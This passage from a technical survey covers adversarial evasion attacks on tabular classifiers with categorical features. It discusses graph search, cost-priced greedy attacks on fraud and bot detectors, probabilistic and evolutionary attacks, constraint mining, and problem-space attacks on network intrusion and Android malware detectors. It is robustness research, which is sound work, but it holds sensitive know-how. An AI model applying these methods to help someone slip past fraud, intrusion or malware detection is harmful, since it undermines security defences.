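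They tested the method on a logistic regression that detects Twitter bots. They sorted each numerical field into 20 buckets and one-hot encoded the result, and each edge moved one field to a neighbouring bucket or changed whether the account had used a particular app. Evading the model took an average of 2.2 such steps across the 41 test accounts it classified as bots, and getting it to classify them as human with at least 75% confidence took an average of 3.9.

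The minimum costs were up to 26 times the continuous L1 distance to the boundary, and up to 486 times in the high-confidence attack. Allowing fractional values in the continuous distance explains only part of this gap. Moving a field from bucket 3 to bucket 10 changes two one-hot columns, an L1 distance of 2, but takes seven steps in the graph, each with a cost of 2. The gap therefore also reflects the decision to count every bucket along the way.

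A* examined up to 32 times fewer records than uniform-cost search. Multiplying the estimate by a factor ε above 1 makes the search even faster and guarantees a cost of at most ε times the minimum. With ε = 5, the running time fell by three orders of magnitude, yet every example in the basic attack still had the minimum cost. A version that kept only the best candidate at each step also found a minimum-cost example every time, although it has no guarantee. For this linear model, the guarantee was therefore mainly useful for confirming that the faster methods found minimum-cost examples.

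The guarantee is harder to obtain for other models. For a neural network, computing a valid lower bound on the distance takes a lot of computation, and treating the network as linear around the current record is faster but can overestimate the distance. The guarantee also applies only to the model under attack. Between 38% and 74% of the lowest-cost examples fooled four other models trained on the same data, compared with at least 84% of the high-confidence examples.

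Tree ensembles allow a different exact method. In *Evasion and Hardening of Tree Ensemble Classifiers*, Kantchelian, Tygar and Joseph (2015) find the nearest evading input with a mixed-integer linear program, which optimises over both whole-number and real-number variables. The one-hot rule can be written directly as a linear constraint on variables that are 0 or 1.

Relation constraints can disconnect a graph whose edges change only one field. If http cannot run over UDP and domain_u cannot run over TCP, changing only the protocol or only the service of the running record to match an ordinary name lookup produces an invalid record. Adding an edge that changes both fields together connects the two records.

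### Putting a price on each swap

Edges can have any positive cost, so the cost can be in money. Kulynych and colleagues repeated their bot experiment with approximate market prices of $2 for a tweet or reply and $0.025 for a like or retweet, and allowed the attacker to increase the number of each but not reduce it. Under these rules, 70% of the bots could evade the model, at an average minimum cost of $35.70. For evasion with 75% confidence, the figures were 19% and $57.60. Both averages exclude bots that could not evade the model at any price.

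Kireev, Kulynych and Troncoso (2022), in *Adversarial Robustness for Tabular Data through Cost and Utility Awareness*, argue that the main limit on tabular attacks should be the attacker's cost instead of distance. They also calculate the attacker's profit by subtracting the cost from the gain, since a fraudster would not spend $20 to get a $10 payment through. They estimate prices for three datasets.

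| Dataset | Size | What the attacker can change | Estimated prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| TwitterBot | over 3,400 accounts | activity such as tweets and likes | $0.025 to $2 per unit |
| IEEECIS (payment fraud) | about 600,000 transactions | device type, email domain, card type | $0.10, $0.20, $20 |
| HomeCredit (loans) | about 300,000 applicants | 28 of 33 fields | $0.10 for the weekday of the application, $1,000 for education level |

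Some of these prices come from darknet marketplaces and others are illustrative guesses. The attack, Universal Greedy, needs only the model's scores. At each step it moves from the current record v to the record t with the highest value of

(f(t) − f(v)) / c(v, t),

where f is the model's score for the class the attacker wants and c is the price of the change. It therefore buys the largest improvement per dollar.

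On IEEECIS, the attack succeeded on 45.32% of correctly classified transactions with a budget of $10, averaged over three models. A new card costs $20, so these successes came entirely from changing the device type and email domain. With $30, the rate was 56.57%. The published rate for an unlimited budget is 68.20%, which is puzzling because a $30 budget already covers the $20.30 needed to change all three fields. With wider beams of 10 and 100, the $30 and unlimited budgets had the same rate, about 56%, so 56.57% seems the safer figure.

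Kireev and colleagues also compared Universal Greedy with uniform-cost search, which finds the minimum cost. Universal Greedy's median cost was the same and its mean was 1.8 times as high, but a few of its examples cost over 100 times more than necessary. The scoring rule can produce such cases because it ranks changes by improvement per dollar. Suppose changing a transaction's device type costs $0.10 and raises its benign score by 0.004, which is enough to evade the model, while a new card costs $20 and raises the score by 0.9. The device change gives 0.04 per dollar and the card gives 0.045, so the attack spends $20 instead of $0.10. It would avoid this if it checked whether any single swap evades the model before applying the rule.

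Nearly every IEEECIS transaction could evade detection by the neural network TabNet, for an average profit of $125. The success rate against logistic regression was at least 50 percentage points lower, but that model's accuracy was only 62%.

### Optimising probabilities and then sampling

Graph methods become slow when there are many fields with many categories. Xu, He and colleagues (2022), in *Probabilistic Categorical Adversarial Attack and Adversarial Training*, replace the search with a continuous problem that can be solved with gradients. The attack gives each field a set of probabilities π over its categories. It adjusts π to maximise the expected loss of records drawn from it, while keeping the probability of changing too many fields low. It then draws records from π, each of which has one category per field.

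Random draws have no gradient, so the attack approximates them with the Gumbel-softmax method. It adds random noise gⱼ from a Gumbel distribution to the logarithm of each probability and computes

xⱼ = exp((log πⱼ + gⱼ)/τ) / Σₖ exp((log πₖ + gₖ)/τ).

The category with the largest log πⱼ + gⱼ is an exact random draw from π. The formula makes this choice smooth, and the temperature τ controls how close the result is to a one-hot vector. For example, if the protocol probabilities are (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) and the noise is (0.1, 1.6, −0.3), the sums are about (−0.26, −0.01, −2.60), so the second protocol is drawn.

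| Temperature | tcp | udp | icmp |
|---|---|---|---|
| τ = 1 | 0.42 | 0.54 | 0.04 |
| τ = 0.1 | 0.08 | 0.92 | 0.00 |

In this draw, the noise shifts the result towards udp, although tcp is more likely overall. Because xⱼ changes smoothly with π, the attack can compute a gradient for each draw and update π using the average over several draws.

The final draws are structurally valid, but the optimisation runs the model on fractional vectors, so the researcher has to test each draw on the model to see whether it succeeds.

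Because the attack draws each field independently, it can combine valid categories into an invalid input. If the best options are to keep tcp with http or switch to udp with domain_u, the attack might assign each protocol and each service a probability of 0.5. Half of the draws would then pair a protocol with the wrong service.

The limit on changed fields is also approximate. The attack sums −log q over the fields, where q is the probability that a field keeps its original category, and penalises sums above a threshold. Two fields with q = 0.5 add 1.39 in total, while one field with q = 0.01 adds 4.61, although both change about one field on average. The penalty therefore favours many uncertain changes over one near-certain change, and individual draws can exceed the limit. The researcher should count the changed fields in every draw and discard any draw that exceeds it.

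The method's main advantage is that the number of passes through the model depends on the number of draws and iterations, not on the number of categories. Xu and colleagues compare this with searches that try every combination for the most influential fields, whose computation grows as d^ε for d categories and ε changed fields. The advantage would be small on NSL-KDD, where an attack with 100 iterations and 20 draws in each would need 2,000 forward and backward passes, while full enumeration needs only about 2,000 forward passes. The clipping step is worth checking when reimplementing the method, because the printed algorithm takes the maximum of each weight and its upper limit, when presumably it should take the minimum.

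### What makes a learned representation return a valid record

Some attacks use a learned embedding, which maps mixed records into a continuous space where similar records lie close together. An attack that moves a point within that space must then turn the new point back into a record. A decoder might output (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) for the protocol, which is not one-hot and still needs repair.

Mathov and colleagues avoid this step by changing the original fields and using the embedding only for guidance. They train an embedding network and add a simple classifier to it to form a surrogate for the target model. At each step, the attack selects the changeable field with the largest gradient, computes a change for all the fields selected so far, and moves each value to the nearest permitted one. The objective also penalises large moves within the embedding to discourage unlikely records.

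Each category's validity therefore comes from the final projection, which treats fields separately. Mathov and colleagues call a record consistent if its combination of values is sufficiently probable, but they acknowledge that the projection does not guarantee consistency. The embedding may make strange combinations less common, but it can't rule them out.

The adversarial examples were made from 500 records in each of three datasets, then tested on models the attack had not used, including a gradient-boosted tree model.

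| Dataset | Success on the surrogate | Fields changed on average | Transfer to boosted trees | Transfer after adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Home loans | 98.20% | 2.27 | 38.29% | 44.26% |
| Intensive care | 94.40% | 3.51 | 27.00% | 36.32% |
| Airbnb prices | 99.80% | 5.28 | 14.42% | 29.78% |

The adjusted attack selected fields by their importance in the target model, which requires some knowledge of that model. Mathov and colleagues describe the transfer rates as high, but most of the examples failed against the boosted trees even after the adjustment. The success rates above 94% apply to a model that the attackers built themselves, so they are weak evidence of how often the attack would work on somebody else's model.

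### Evolutionary search and CAA

MOEVA2, which Simonetto and colleagues call MOEVA, searches with a genetic algorithm. It keeps a population of altered records, combines and mutates them to make new ones, and selects the best for the next round. If the software copies each categorical field from a parent as a unit, every offspring has valid one-hot blocks. The algorithm needs no gradients, so it also works on tree models, and it supports rules between fields. Simonetto and colleagues ran it for 100 generations with 100 new candidates in each, or about 10,000 model evaluations per record.

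The combined attack, CAA, saves time by running the gradient attack CAPGD first and using MOEVA only on records for which CAPGD fails. The two attacks succeed on partly different records. Across all the experiments, CAPGD was the only one of three attacks to succeed on 477 records, MOEVA on 953, and BF*, a version of the graph search by Kulynych and colleagues, on 5.

The table gives robust accuracy, the share of attacked-class records that the model still classifies correctly, for five of the 20 combinations of dataset and network.

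| Data and network | No attack | CAPGD | BF* | MOEVA | CAA | Seconds, MOEVA / CAA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing, TabTransformer | 93.6 | 10.9 | 93.2 | 18.2 | 8.9 | 75 / 17 |
| Credit, STG | 66.4 | 55.5 | 53.0 | 55.4 | 53.6 | 60 / 57 |
| Botnet, TabNet | 96.1 | 96.1 | 13.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 157 / 182 |
| Botnet, STG | 95.3 | 95.3 | 95.3 | 95.3 | 95.3 | 105 / 119 |
| Hospital, TabNet | 79.7 | 10.2 | 73.1 | 13.9 | 5.3 | 77 / 25 |

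CAA was at least as strong as the other attacks in 19 of the 20 combinations. It saved the most time where CAPGD already succeeded on most records, and was slightly slower than MOEVA on the botnet data, where CAPGD never succeeded.

These results are not a fair test of graph search on categories. BF* was limited to 100 iterations and does not support rules between fields, and the botnet data has 360 such rules. The L2 limit of 0.5 was also too small for any category swap, unless preprocessing had scaled down the one-hot columns.

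High robust accuracy under MOEVA can also mean that the search stopped too early. On the botnet data, the RLN network kept 94.0% accuracy after 100 generations, but this fell below 40% after 200 and to zero after 1,000. On the credit data, STG's robust accuracy rose from 38.5% to 48.9% when the L2 budget increased from 1 to 5. A perfect attack could never do worse with the larger budget, because every valid example within the smaller budget is also within the larger one. MOEVA presumably did worse because the same number of evaluations had to cover a much larger space.

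### Copying combinations from the data

A2PM, the adaptative perturbation pattern method, restricts the search to combinations of categories that already occur in the data. It lists the combinations found in each class and replaces a record's combination with another from the same class. It changes numerical fields within intervals also derived from the data. If the malicious training records contain 40 combinations of protocol, service and flag, the attack has 39 alternatives instead of 2,309.

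This avoids most impossible pairs, such as http over UDP, without hand-written rules. However, it misses combinations that are absent from the data but that an attacker could produce, so a failed attack is weak evidence of robustness. A successful attack can still be informative, as in the CatBoost experiment by Silva and colleagues.

### Choosing a method

For a dataset with only a few categorical fields, such as NSL-KDD, enumeration is the best starting point. It also lets a researcher count the successful swaps that a faster heuristic attack misses, which is impossible from the heuristic's results alone. With dozens of fields, a researcher can enumerate single and double swaps and then use a heuristic for larger changes.

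| Method | Access to the model | Cost per record | Guarantee | Effect of many categories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enumeration | labels | every combination (2,309 queries on NSL-KDD) | finds any successful set of swaps, with numerical fields fixed | quickly becomes impractical |
| Swap score | gradients | one forward and one backward pass per swap | exact only for linear models | almost none |
| Greedy search | scores | at most 229 queries on NSL-KDD | 63% of the best effect, if returns diminish | cost grows in proportion |
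| A* search | full | varies, exponential at worst | lowest cost for this model, given a valid lower bound | can become impractical |
| Mixed-integer program | full, tree ensembles | solver time | nearest evading input | more variables to solve for |
| Universal Greedy | scores | up to thousands of queries | none | cost grows in proportion |
| Probabilistic attack | gradients | draws × iterations | none | almost none |
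| Surrogate with embedding | training data | training a surrogate, then one query per example | none | needs enough data per category |
| MOEVA | scores | about 10,000 evaluations | none | may need more generations |
| CAA | gradients and scores | CAPGD, then MOEVA if it fails | none | as for MOEVA |
| A2PM | labels and sample data | one query per attempt | categories occur together in the data | depends on the combinations observed |

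## Ruling out combinations of values that cannot occur together

Changing categories directly keeps every one-hot block valid but can still create an impossible record, such as the running example's web connection moved from TCP to UDP:

x′ = (0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 0, 1, 0, 0, 0.2, 0.3).

This vector passes every structural check, so a program needs a relation constraint between protocol and service to reject it.

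### From protocol to permitted services and flags

Sheatsley, McDaniel and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Examples in Constrained Domains*, write such constraints as implications. They use the term "primary feature" for a field whose value limits the values of other fields, and they choose the protocol as the primary feature of NSL-KDD. For the three services in the running example, the UDP rule is

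protocol = udp ⇒ service = domain_u and flag = SF.

The table shows what they found for the full dataset. The last column counts the encoded columns that can be non-zero under each protocol.

| Protocol | Permitted services | Permitted flags | Usable columns |
|---|---|---|---|
| TCP | http, smtp, ftp and most others | all 11 | 112 |
| UDP | domain_u, ntp_u, tftp_u, private, other | SF | 27 |
| ICMP | eco_i, ecr_i, red_i, tim_i, urh_i, urp_i | SF | 29 |

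An attack that changes the example record's protocol to UDP therefore has to replace the service http but can keep the flag SF. A flag of S0 or REJ would also have to change. A complete NSL-KDD record also has 12 columns about the content of a TCP session, such as whether a user logged in and how many logins failed. These must all be 0 for a UDP connection.

Nine services belong only to UDP or ICMP, which leaves 61 that can run over TCP. The rules therefore allow 61 × 11 + 5 + 6 = 682 of the 2,310 combinations of protocol, service and flag, or about 30%. They allow 70 of the 81 single swaps from the running record, but neither protocol swap. An attack that changes one field at a time can reach UDP by first changing http to private, which can run over both TCP and UDP. It can't reach ICMP this way because TCP and ICMP have no service in common, so it would have to change the protocol and service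 at once.

Rules based on the protocol miss some impossible records. Suppose an attack changes the running record's flag from SF to REJ but leaves bytes sent at 300. TCP permits both http and REJ, but a rejected connection sends no data. Ruling this out requires a constraint between a category and a number: flag = REJ ⇒ bytes sent = 0.

### Rules from experts and from observed pairs

Many researchers write their rules by hand, using protocol specifications or expert knowledge. Dyrmishi and colleagues found 14 studies that did so. In *Constraining Adversarial Attacks on Network Intrusion Detection Systems*, Alhussien, Aleroud and colleagues (2024) use four types of rule: which fields can change, which values each field can take, how fields depend on each other, and how closely the altered data must match the original mean and standard deviation. One dependency is that the average gap between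 packets equals a flow's duration divided by its number of packets. They keep protocol, service and connection state fixed, which keeps the three consistent with each other but also rules out every category swap.

Expert rules can cover combinations that never appear in the data, but someone has to write them for each new dataset. Sheatsley and colleagues instead derived their 2020 lists from training data, permitting a value under a protocol if at least one training record contains both. One malformed record is therefore enough to permit an impossible pair. The lists also forbid any possible pair missing from the training data, and Sheatsley and colleagues acknowledge that some of their rules may forbid combinations that the protocols allow.

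### Learning rules with Valiant's algorithm

In *On the Robustness of Domain Constraints*, Sheatsley, Hoak and colleagues (2021) learn more general rules with an algorithm that Leslie Valiant published in 1984. The algorithm starts with every possible rule of a given form and deletes any rule that a training record breaks.

They illustrate it with two protocols and three services. The service ssh (remote login) runs over TCP, ntp (clock synchronisation) over UDP, and dns (name lookup) over either. Each candidate rule has the form "the protocol is in set A, or the service is in set B". Leaving out empty and complete sets, there are 2 choices for A and 6 for B, so the algorithm starts with 12 rules. The training data contain tcp with ssh, tcp with dns, udp with dns, and udp with ntp. Only two rules hold for all four:

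- protocol = tcp, or service ∈ {dns, ntp}
- protocol = udp, or service ∈ {ssh, dns}

Together they forbid ssh over UDP and ntp over TCP, and permit everything else.

The number of candidate rules grows exponentially with the number of values per field, so Sheatsley and colleagues allowed only one value in each set in their experiments. They also chose this limit because they wanted the most permissive rules, to test the least restricted attacker. But with this limit, the algorithm can't learn either rule in their example. "Protocol = tcp, or service = dns" fails for ntp over UDP, and "protocol = tcp, or service = ntp" fails for dns over UDP. The algorithm deletes all six single-value rules, so it would accept ssh over UDP.

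The running example has the same problem. If the only fields are protocol, service and flag, single-value rules can require every connection to use TCP or have the flag SF, but they cannot rule out http over UDP. UDP connections use several services, and a single-value rule can specify only one.

Allowing more values per set makes the rules stricter, until they accept only the training data. In another small example by Sheatsley and colleagues, 4 of 16 possible records occur in the data. Single-value rules accept 7 records, two-value rules accept 5, and three-value rules accept only those 4.

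Sheatsley and colleagues reduced NSL-KDD to 11 fields and a phishing dataset to 10, and grouped continuous values into ranges. The algorithm learned 5,330 rules for NSL-KDD in three minutes, and 1,995 for the phishing data in seven seconds. The NSL-KDD rules included the link between REJ and zero bytes. Rules learned from the training records alone rejected 1.7% of the genuine test records in NSL-KDD and 0.45% in the phishing data.

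Learned rules also go out of date. For example, web traffic over UDP is absent from the 1998 data but is now common because HTTP/3 uses it. A new record can delete an obsolete rule immediately, but restoring a deleted rule requires repeating the learning or having kept a log of which record deleted it.

### Mining denial constraints

Ben-Tov and colleagues use denial constraints, which come from database research. A denial constraint lists conditions that cannot all hold for a pair of records. For example,

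not (x.service = x′.service and x.protocol ≠ x′.protocol)

forbids two records with the same service but different protocols. To check a new record x, CaFA substitutes a training record for x′. If x′ is the running record, the constraint becomes "a record whose service is http cannot have a protocol other than tcp". This is the rule that single-value clauses could not express. Conditions can also use < and >, so the method doesn't need to divide numbers into ranges.

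CaFA mines these constraints with the program FastADC, which tolerates violations of up to 1%, so a few malformed records don't eliminate a useful rule. Because substituting every training record into every constraint would produce far too many checks, Ben-Tov and colleagues rank the constraints, favouring those that are short, well supported by the data and rarely broken. For most experiments, they keep the top 5,000 and pair each with the training record that gives the best compliance.

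### Soundness and completeness

To compare sets of rules, Ben-Tov and colleagues use two properties:

- A set is complete if every genuine record satisfies it.
- A set is sound if every vector that satisfies it is genuine.

A set of rules is complete if it accepts every record that can occur, and sound if it rejects every record that cannot. A useful set needs both properties, since a set with no rules is complete and a set that rejects everything is sound.

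Nobody can list every genuine record, so CaFA's evaluation estimates soundness and completeness. Estimated completeness is the share of test records that satisfy the mined rules. To estimate soundness, the researchers start with a few trusted "golden" rules. They take test records that satisfy the mined rules, change each one to break a golden rule, and measure how often the mined rules reject the result. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two estimates. The table gives the results for the bank-marketing data.

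| Rule set | Number of rules | Completeness | Soundness | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Valiant, single values | 51,000 | 99.1% | 7.9% | 14.7% |
| Denial constraints, small set | 100 | 99.1% | 7.1% | 13.3% |
| Denial constraints, chosen set | 5,000 | 88.3% | 75.1% | 81.2% |
| Denial constraints, large set | 3.5 million | 14.4% | 100% | 25.2% |

Valiant's rules missed more than nine in ten of the deliberate violations. The chosen denial constraints caught three-quarters of them, but also rejected 11.7% of genuine records in the bank data, 15.3% in the Adult data and 4.6% in the phishing data.

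The soundness figures depend on the golden rules, but two of the four for the bank data rule out combinations that are unusual but possible. One requires every student to be single and at most 35 years old, and 0.2% of the bank's own records break it. Another requires every administrator to have secondary education, although an administrator could have a degree. A mined rule set can therefore gain soundness by excluding real people. The other two golden rules concern a client's contact history and are true by definition, since the outcome of the previous campaign must be unknown if the bank has never contacted the client before.

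### A possible connection that the rules forbid

A rule can wrongly exclude a rare combination, such as DNS over TCP. DNS can use TCP when an answer is too long for a UDP reply, and NSL-KDD has a separate service value, "domain", for DNS lookups over TCP. Alhussien and colleagues give DNS over TCP as an example of invalid traffic, whereas Sheatsley and colleagues permit it in their 2021 example.

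Suppose a dataset uses one service value, dns, for all lookups, and 3 in 1,000 of them run over TCP. Whether the rules allow dns with TCP then depends on where the rules came from.

| Source of the rule | DNS over TCP |
|---|---|
| Expert who believes DNS uses only UDP | always forbidden |
| Observed pairs, 200 lookups in the training data | forbidden with probability 0.997²⁰⁰ ≈ 55% |
| Observed pairs, 1,000 lookups in the training data | forbidden with probability 0.997¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 5% |
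| Denial constraint with 1% tolerance | may be forbidden even if it occurs in the training data |

The last row follows from counting pairs. If 997 of 1,000 lookups use UDP and 3 use TCP, then 2 × 997 × 3 = 5,982 of the 999,000 ordered pairs (0.6%) share a service but differ in protocol. The miner can therefore keep the constraint that records with the same service have the same protocol, despite the three TCP lookups.

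Suppose an attacker evades the detector by moving a malicious lookup from UDP to TCP. A researcher using the wrong rule would count this example as infeasible, and the detector would look more robust than it is. Running the rules on clean records exposes the mistake if those records include a TCP lookup. Otherwise, someone has to check the rule against the protocol's specification.

### Enforcing rules while the attack runs

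The adaptive JSMA, from the 2020 paper by Sheatsley and colleagues, corrects related columns after each change. The original JSMA either raises columns throughout an attack or lowers them throughout, while the adaptive version picks the better direction each time. Once it has selected a column, it applies the protocol rules:

1. If the column represents a protocol, the attack switches the record to that protocol.
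2. If only one protocol permits the column's value, the attack switches to that protocol.
3. If several protocols permit the value but the current one does not, the attack switches to whichever of them has the most influence on the model.
4. After a switch, the attack sets every column that the new protocol forbids to 0, and restricts later changes to permitted columns.

For example, if the attack changes a UDP record's service from tftp_u to ftp, it also changes the protocol to TCP, because ftp runs only over TCP.

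The printed algorithm can leave a record with no service when the attack selects the protocol first. If the attack switches the running record to udp, step 4 sets the http column to 0, but no step sets another service to 1. Unless a later change adds one, the service block ends as (0, 0, 0), so the output still needs a structural check. Step 4 also works only if a stored 0 means "absent", which is not true of standardised columns.

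Penalties like those in CAPGD can also enforce rules between categorical fields. For the rule that a UDP connection in the running example must use domain_u, a suitable penalty is

penalty(z) = max(0, z_udp − z_domain_u).

On valid one-hot blocks, the penalty is 1 if the record breaks the rule and 0 otherwise. If the attack raises the udp column alone by 0.1, the penalty is 0.1. If it raises udp and domain_u together, the penalty stays at 0. The gradient therefore steers the attack toward changing both fields at once, which a search over single swaps cannot do.

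*On the Robustness of Tabular Foundation Models* (2025) explains that MOEVA treats rule violations, misclassification and distance as separate objectives instead of adding penalties to the loss. *Constraint-Guided Prediction Refinement via Deterministic Diffusion Trajectories* (2025) adds up the squared violations of six rules on credit data. Its method fooled the network as effectively as existing constrained attacks and broke the rules far less. However, squaring shrinks small violations, so a violation of 0.01 adds only 0.0001 to the penalty. Any penalty method therefore needs a final check against the exact rules.

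### Projecting with a solver

A SAT solver is a program that looks for values that satisfy a set of logical rules. CaFA and the 2021 attacks by Sheatsley and colleagues both use one after perturbing the record. They keep most fields at their perturbed values and use the solver to find new values for the rest.

Whether the attack still works can depend on which fields the solver is allowed to change. Suppose the perturbed record has udp, http and SF. If the solver can change only the service, it must replace http with domain_u, which keeps the attack's switch from tcp to udp. If it can change only the protocol, it must restore tcp, which undoes the switch. The solver doesn't use the model's prediction, so the researcher has to test the projected record on the model again.

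Both attacks first free the fields whose current values satisfy the fewest rules. (Sheatsley and colleagues call these fields the "most constrained", while Ben-Tov and colleagues call the same fields the "least constrained".) Sheatsley and colleagues free up to 20% of the fields, or 2 of the 10 in the phishing data. CaFA can free up to 50%, but uses binary search to find the smallest number that gives a solution. Binary search works because freeing another field never removes a solution.

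Sheatsley and colleagues also tried enforcing the learned rules at every step instead of only at the end. In some cases, the rules divided the input space into small, disconnected regions, and the attack could not leave the one where it started. CaFA avoids this problem by applying the mined rules only after TabPGD has finished.

### Whether constraints protect a model

The 2020 paper by Sheatsley and colleagues found that protocol rules gave almost no protection. The adaptive JSMA succeeded against more than 95% of the records it attacked, about the same as on images. Against one NSL-KDD model, it attacked 3,884 correctly classified malicious records and changed about four of the 123 columns in each. It often changed the service to IRC, a chat protocol whose records in the training data were mostly benign. In an experiment on the records that the model classified most confidently, the success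 rate was still close to 50% when the attacker could change only five randomly chosen fields. The revised version of the paper, *Adversarial Examples for Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (Sheatsley, Papernot and colleagues, 2022), came to the same conclusion.

In their 2021 paper, Sheatsley and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion. They attacked models with PGD and with their Constrained Saliency Projection (CSP), which changes one field at a time. Numerical fields moved by 0.01 per iteration, while categories changed completely. Up to 82% of the PGD examples broke the learned rules. On the phishing data, the solver failed to repair about 40% of them, and enforcing the rules restored up to 34% of the model's accuracy. CSP examples were much easier to repair, probably because they changed fewer fields.

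The 2021 attacks may have been less successful than the 2020 attack because they had stricter rules, a weaker way of satisfying them, or both. The 2020 attack had to satisfy only rules about protocols, and it corrected related columns as it went. The 2021 attacks had to satisfy thousands of learned rules and keep every value within the range observed for the record's original class. They mostly repaired violations at the end, and could free only two fields to do so.

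Ben-Tov and colleagues tested the second explanation by running CaFA with single-value Valiant rules on phishing data. The table compares it with PGD and CSP. "Before" and "after" give the share of examples that satisfy the rules before and after projection.

| Attack | Before | After | Misclassified and feasible |
|---|---|---|---|
| CaFA | 77.7% | 100% | 87.6% |
| PGD, tuned by Ben-Tov and colleagues | 3.3% | 100% | 67.1% |
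| PGD, reimplemented from the 2021 paper | 2.8% | 89.4% | 32.4% |
| PGD, 2021 results | 25% | 60% | 60% |
| CSP, 2021 results | 80% | 100% | 60% |

The published 60% is only a rough baseline for CaFA, because the 2021 code was not public, each group trained its own models, and the two groups divided continuous values into ranges differently. The 2021 attacks also had to stay within class-specific ranges, which CaFA's published algorithm does not include. The three attacks that Ben-Tov and colleagues ran are easier to compare. Tuning raised PGD's feasible success rate by 34.7 percentage points, and CaFA's rate was another 20.5 points higher. Tuning alone therefore closed well over half of the gap between the reimplemented PGD and CaFA.

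Ben-Tov and colleagues attribute CaFA's advantage mainly to using step sizes suited to each type of field and freeing as few fields as possible. The table supports the first explanation, because more than three-quarters of CaFA's examples already fooled the model and satisfied the rules before projection. Smaller changes preserve more of the original record, which usually satisfies the rules. CaFA may also have benefited from being able to free up to five fields, while the 2021 attacks could free two.

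This is good evidence that the low success rates in 2021 were largely due to the attacks. It is weaker evidence that relation constraints offer no protection, because single-value Valiant rules are so permissive. If these rules miss as many violations in the phishing data as they did in the bank data, many of the examples CaFA counts as feasible could be impossible records.

CaFA did much worse with stricter rules. On the bank data, its feasible success rate fell from about 78% with a set of denial constraints whose F1 was 13% to about 30% with a stricter set whose F1 was 80%. Some of this drop may come from ruling out records that could occur, since the stricter set rejects more than one in nine genuine records.

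Other studies that report a protective effect don't settle the question. Grini and colleagues filtered the output of ordinary attacks, so they did not test an attack designed to obey the rules. Alhussien and colleagues found that their rules significantly reduced the success of white-box attacks, but those rules also prevented the attacker from changing the protocol, service or connection state.

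The protection also depends on whether a combination is impossible or merely unusual. If no real connection can have it, an attacker can't send it, and the defender needs to do nothing. If it is merely unusual, an attacker may be able to produce it, and the rule helps only if the defender rejects every record that breaks it, which causes false alarms. The learned NSL-KDD rules rejected 1.7% of genuine connections, which would be 17,000 a day on a network that handles a million.

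## Establishing whether a valid vector has a real record behind it

A feasible vector may still not correspond to any real object. For example, the 40-byte version of the running record satisfies every written rule but is too small for the exploit. Adding rules can exclude some of these vectors but not all of them, because some of the missing conditions depend on properties of the object that the vector doesn't record.

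### The inverse feature-mapping problem

Feature extraction is a function φ that turns an object o into a vector x = φ(o). A feature-space attack looks for a change δ that makes the model misclassify x + δ. The attacker then has to find an object o′ for which φ(o′) = x + δ. *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space* (Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues, 2019) analyses this "inverse feature-mapping problem" for software and several other domains.

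Recovering an object from its vector is hard because φ usually has no inverse. Some vectors, such as those with the protocol block (0.9, 0.1, 0), correspond to no object. Others correspond to many, because a record only summarises a connection. The record in the running example includes the number of bytes sent but not their content, so a web exploit and a harmless form submission can have identical vectors.

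Real changes also rarely move one feature alone. Pierazzi and colleagues call the unplanned changes side-effect features, and write the result as

φ(o′) = x + δ + η,

where η is the vector of side effects. Suppose a linear detector gives the running record a maliciousness score of 0.15, with a weight of −1 on the scaled byte count and 2 on the scaled duration. Raising the bytes from 300 to 500 lowers the score by 0.2, to −0.05, so the feature-space attack succeeds. But if the extra bytes also lengthen the connection from 2 to 2.4 seconds, the score rises by 0.08 and the detector catches the connection. Adding 400 bytes and 0.8 seconds instead gives a score of −0.09, which evades the detector despite the side effect.

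An attack that moves a vector well past the decision boundary is more likely to still work after the vector is converted to a real object. Side effects of the conversion cannot increase an attack's confidence if it is already the highest possible under the feature-space constraints. If the attack stops just past the boundary, side effects can raise or lower its confidence, and the attacker usually can't predict which.

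Pierazzi and colleagues prove that a successful attack with a real object exists only if a successful feature-space attack exists under the feature-space rules. They also prove that the converse holds if, for every δ the rules allow, the attacker knows how to change the object to produce exactly x + δ. Image attackers nearly meet this condition because they can set each pixel independently. The first result assumes that the rules accept every vector a real object could produce, so a rule that wrongly forbids DNS over TCP would invalidate it.

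### Four conditions on the changed object

Pierazzi and colleagues also list four conditions that the changed object must meet. The table shows how they apply to the running example and to a loan application.

| Condition | Web attack | Loan application |
|---|---|---|
| Available transformations | The attacker can make the change, for example by sending more data | The applicant can alter the field |
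| Preserved semantics | The exploit still works | The applicant still gets the loan they wanted |
| Plausibility | An analyst who inspects the connection finds nothing odd | A loan officer believes the application |
| Robustness to preprocessing | The change survives filters that drop or rewrite unusual packets | The change survives automatic checks of addresses and documents |

Only the first condition is easy to express as limits on columns. Whether an exploit still works depends on its content, which the record doesn't contain. No general procedure can decide whether two programs behave identically, so Pierazzi and colleagues count semantics as preserved if the original and the changed object both pass a set of tests.

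Attackers can sometimes meet all four conditions. Pierazzi and colleagues attacked DREBIN, an Android malware detector whose columns hold 1 if an app contains a given component, such as a permission or a web address, and 0 otherwise. Their attack copies working code from harmless apps into a malicious one. It also copies the code each piece depends on, which can set further columns to 1. Because the attack only adds code, the malicious part stays intact. In tests on a dataset of 170,000 apps, the attack evaded both DREBIN and a hardened version, taking a few minutes per app on average.

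### Whether the attacker controls the category

In intrusion detection, many researchers assume that an attacker cannot usefully change a categorical field. Alhajjar and colleagues treat protocol, service and flag as immutable in NSL-KDD because changing them would stop the traffic from working. They classify 93 of the 122 columns as immutable, including all 84 in the three one-hot blocks. An attack that follows this rule can't produce an invalid block, but it also can't reveal how the model responds to a change of category.

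Most of the 29 mutable columns can only increase, because padding a transmission is safer than removing part of it. In UNSW-NB15, 23 of the 196 columns are mutable. A few of those can also decrease, such as the time-to-live value, which the sender sets.

Keeping the categories fixed did not protect the models. Before any attack, eleven classifiers labelled an average of 36.8% of malicious NSL-KDD records as normal. The average rose to between 57.1% and 66.4% under the paper's three main attacks, and to 58.3% under a simple baseline that raised the values in randomly chosen mutable columns. These results apply only to feature space, because Alhajjar and colleagues did not generate traffic from the altered records.

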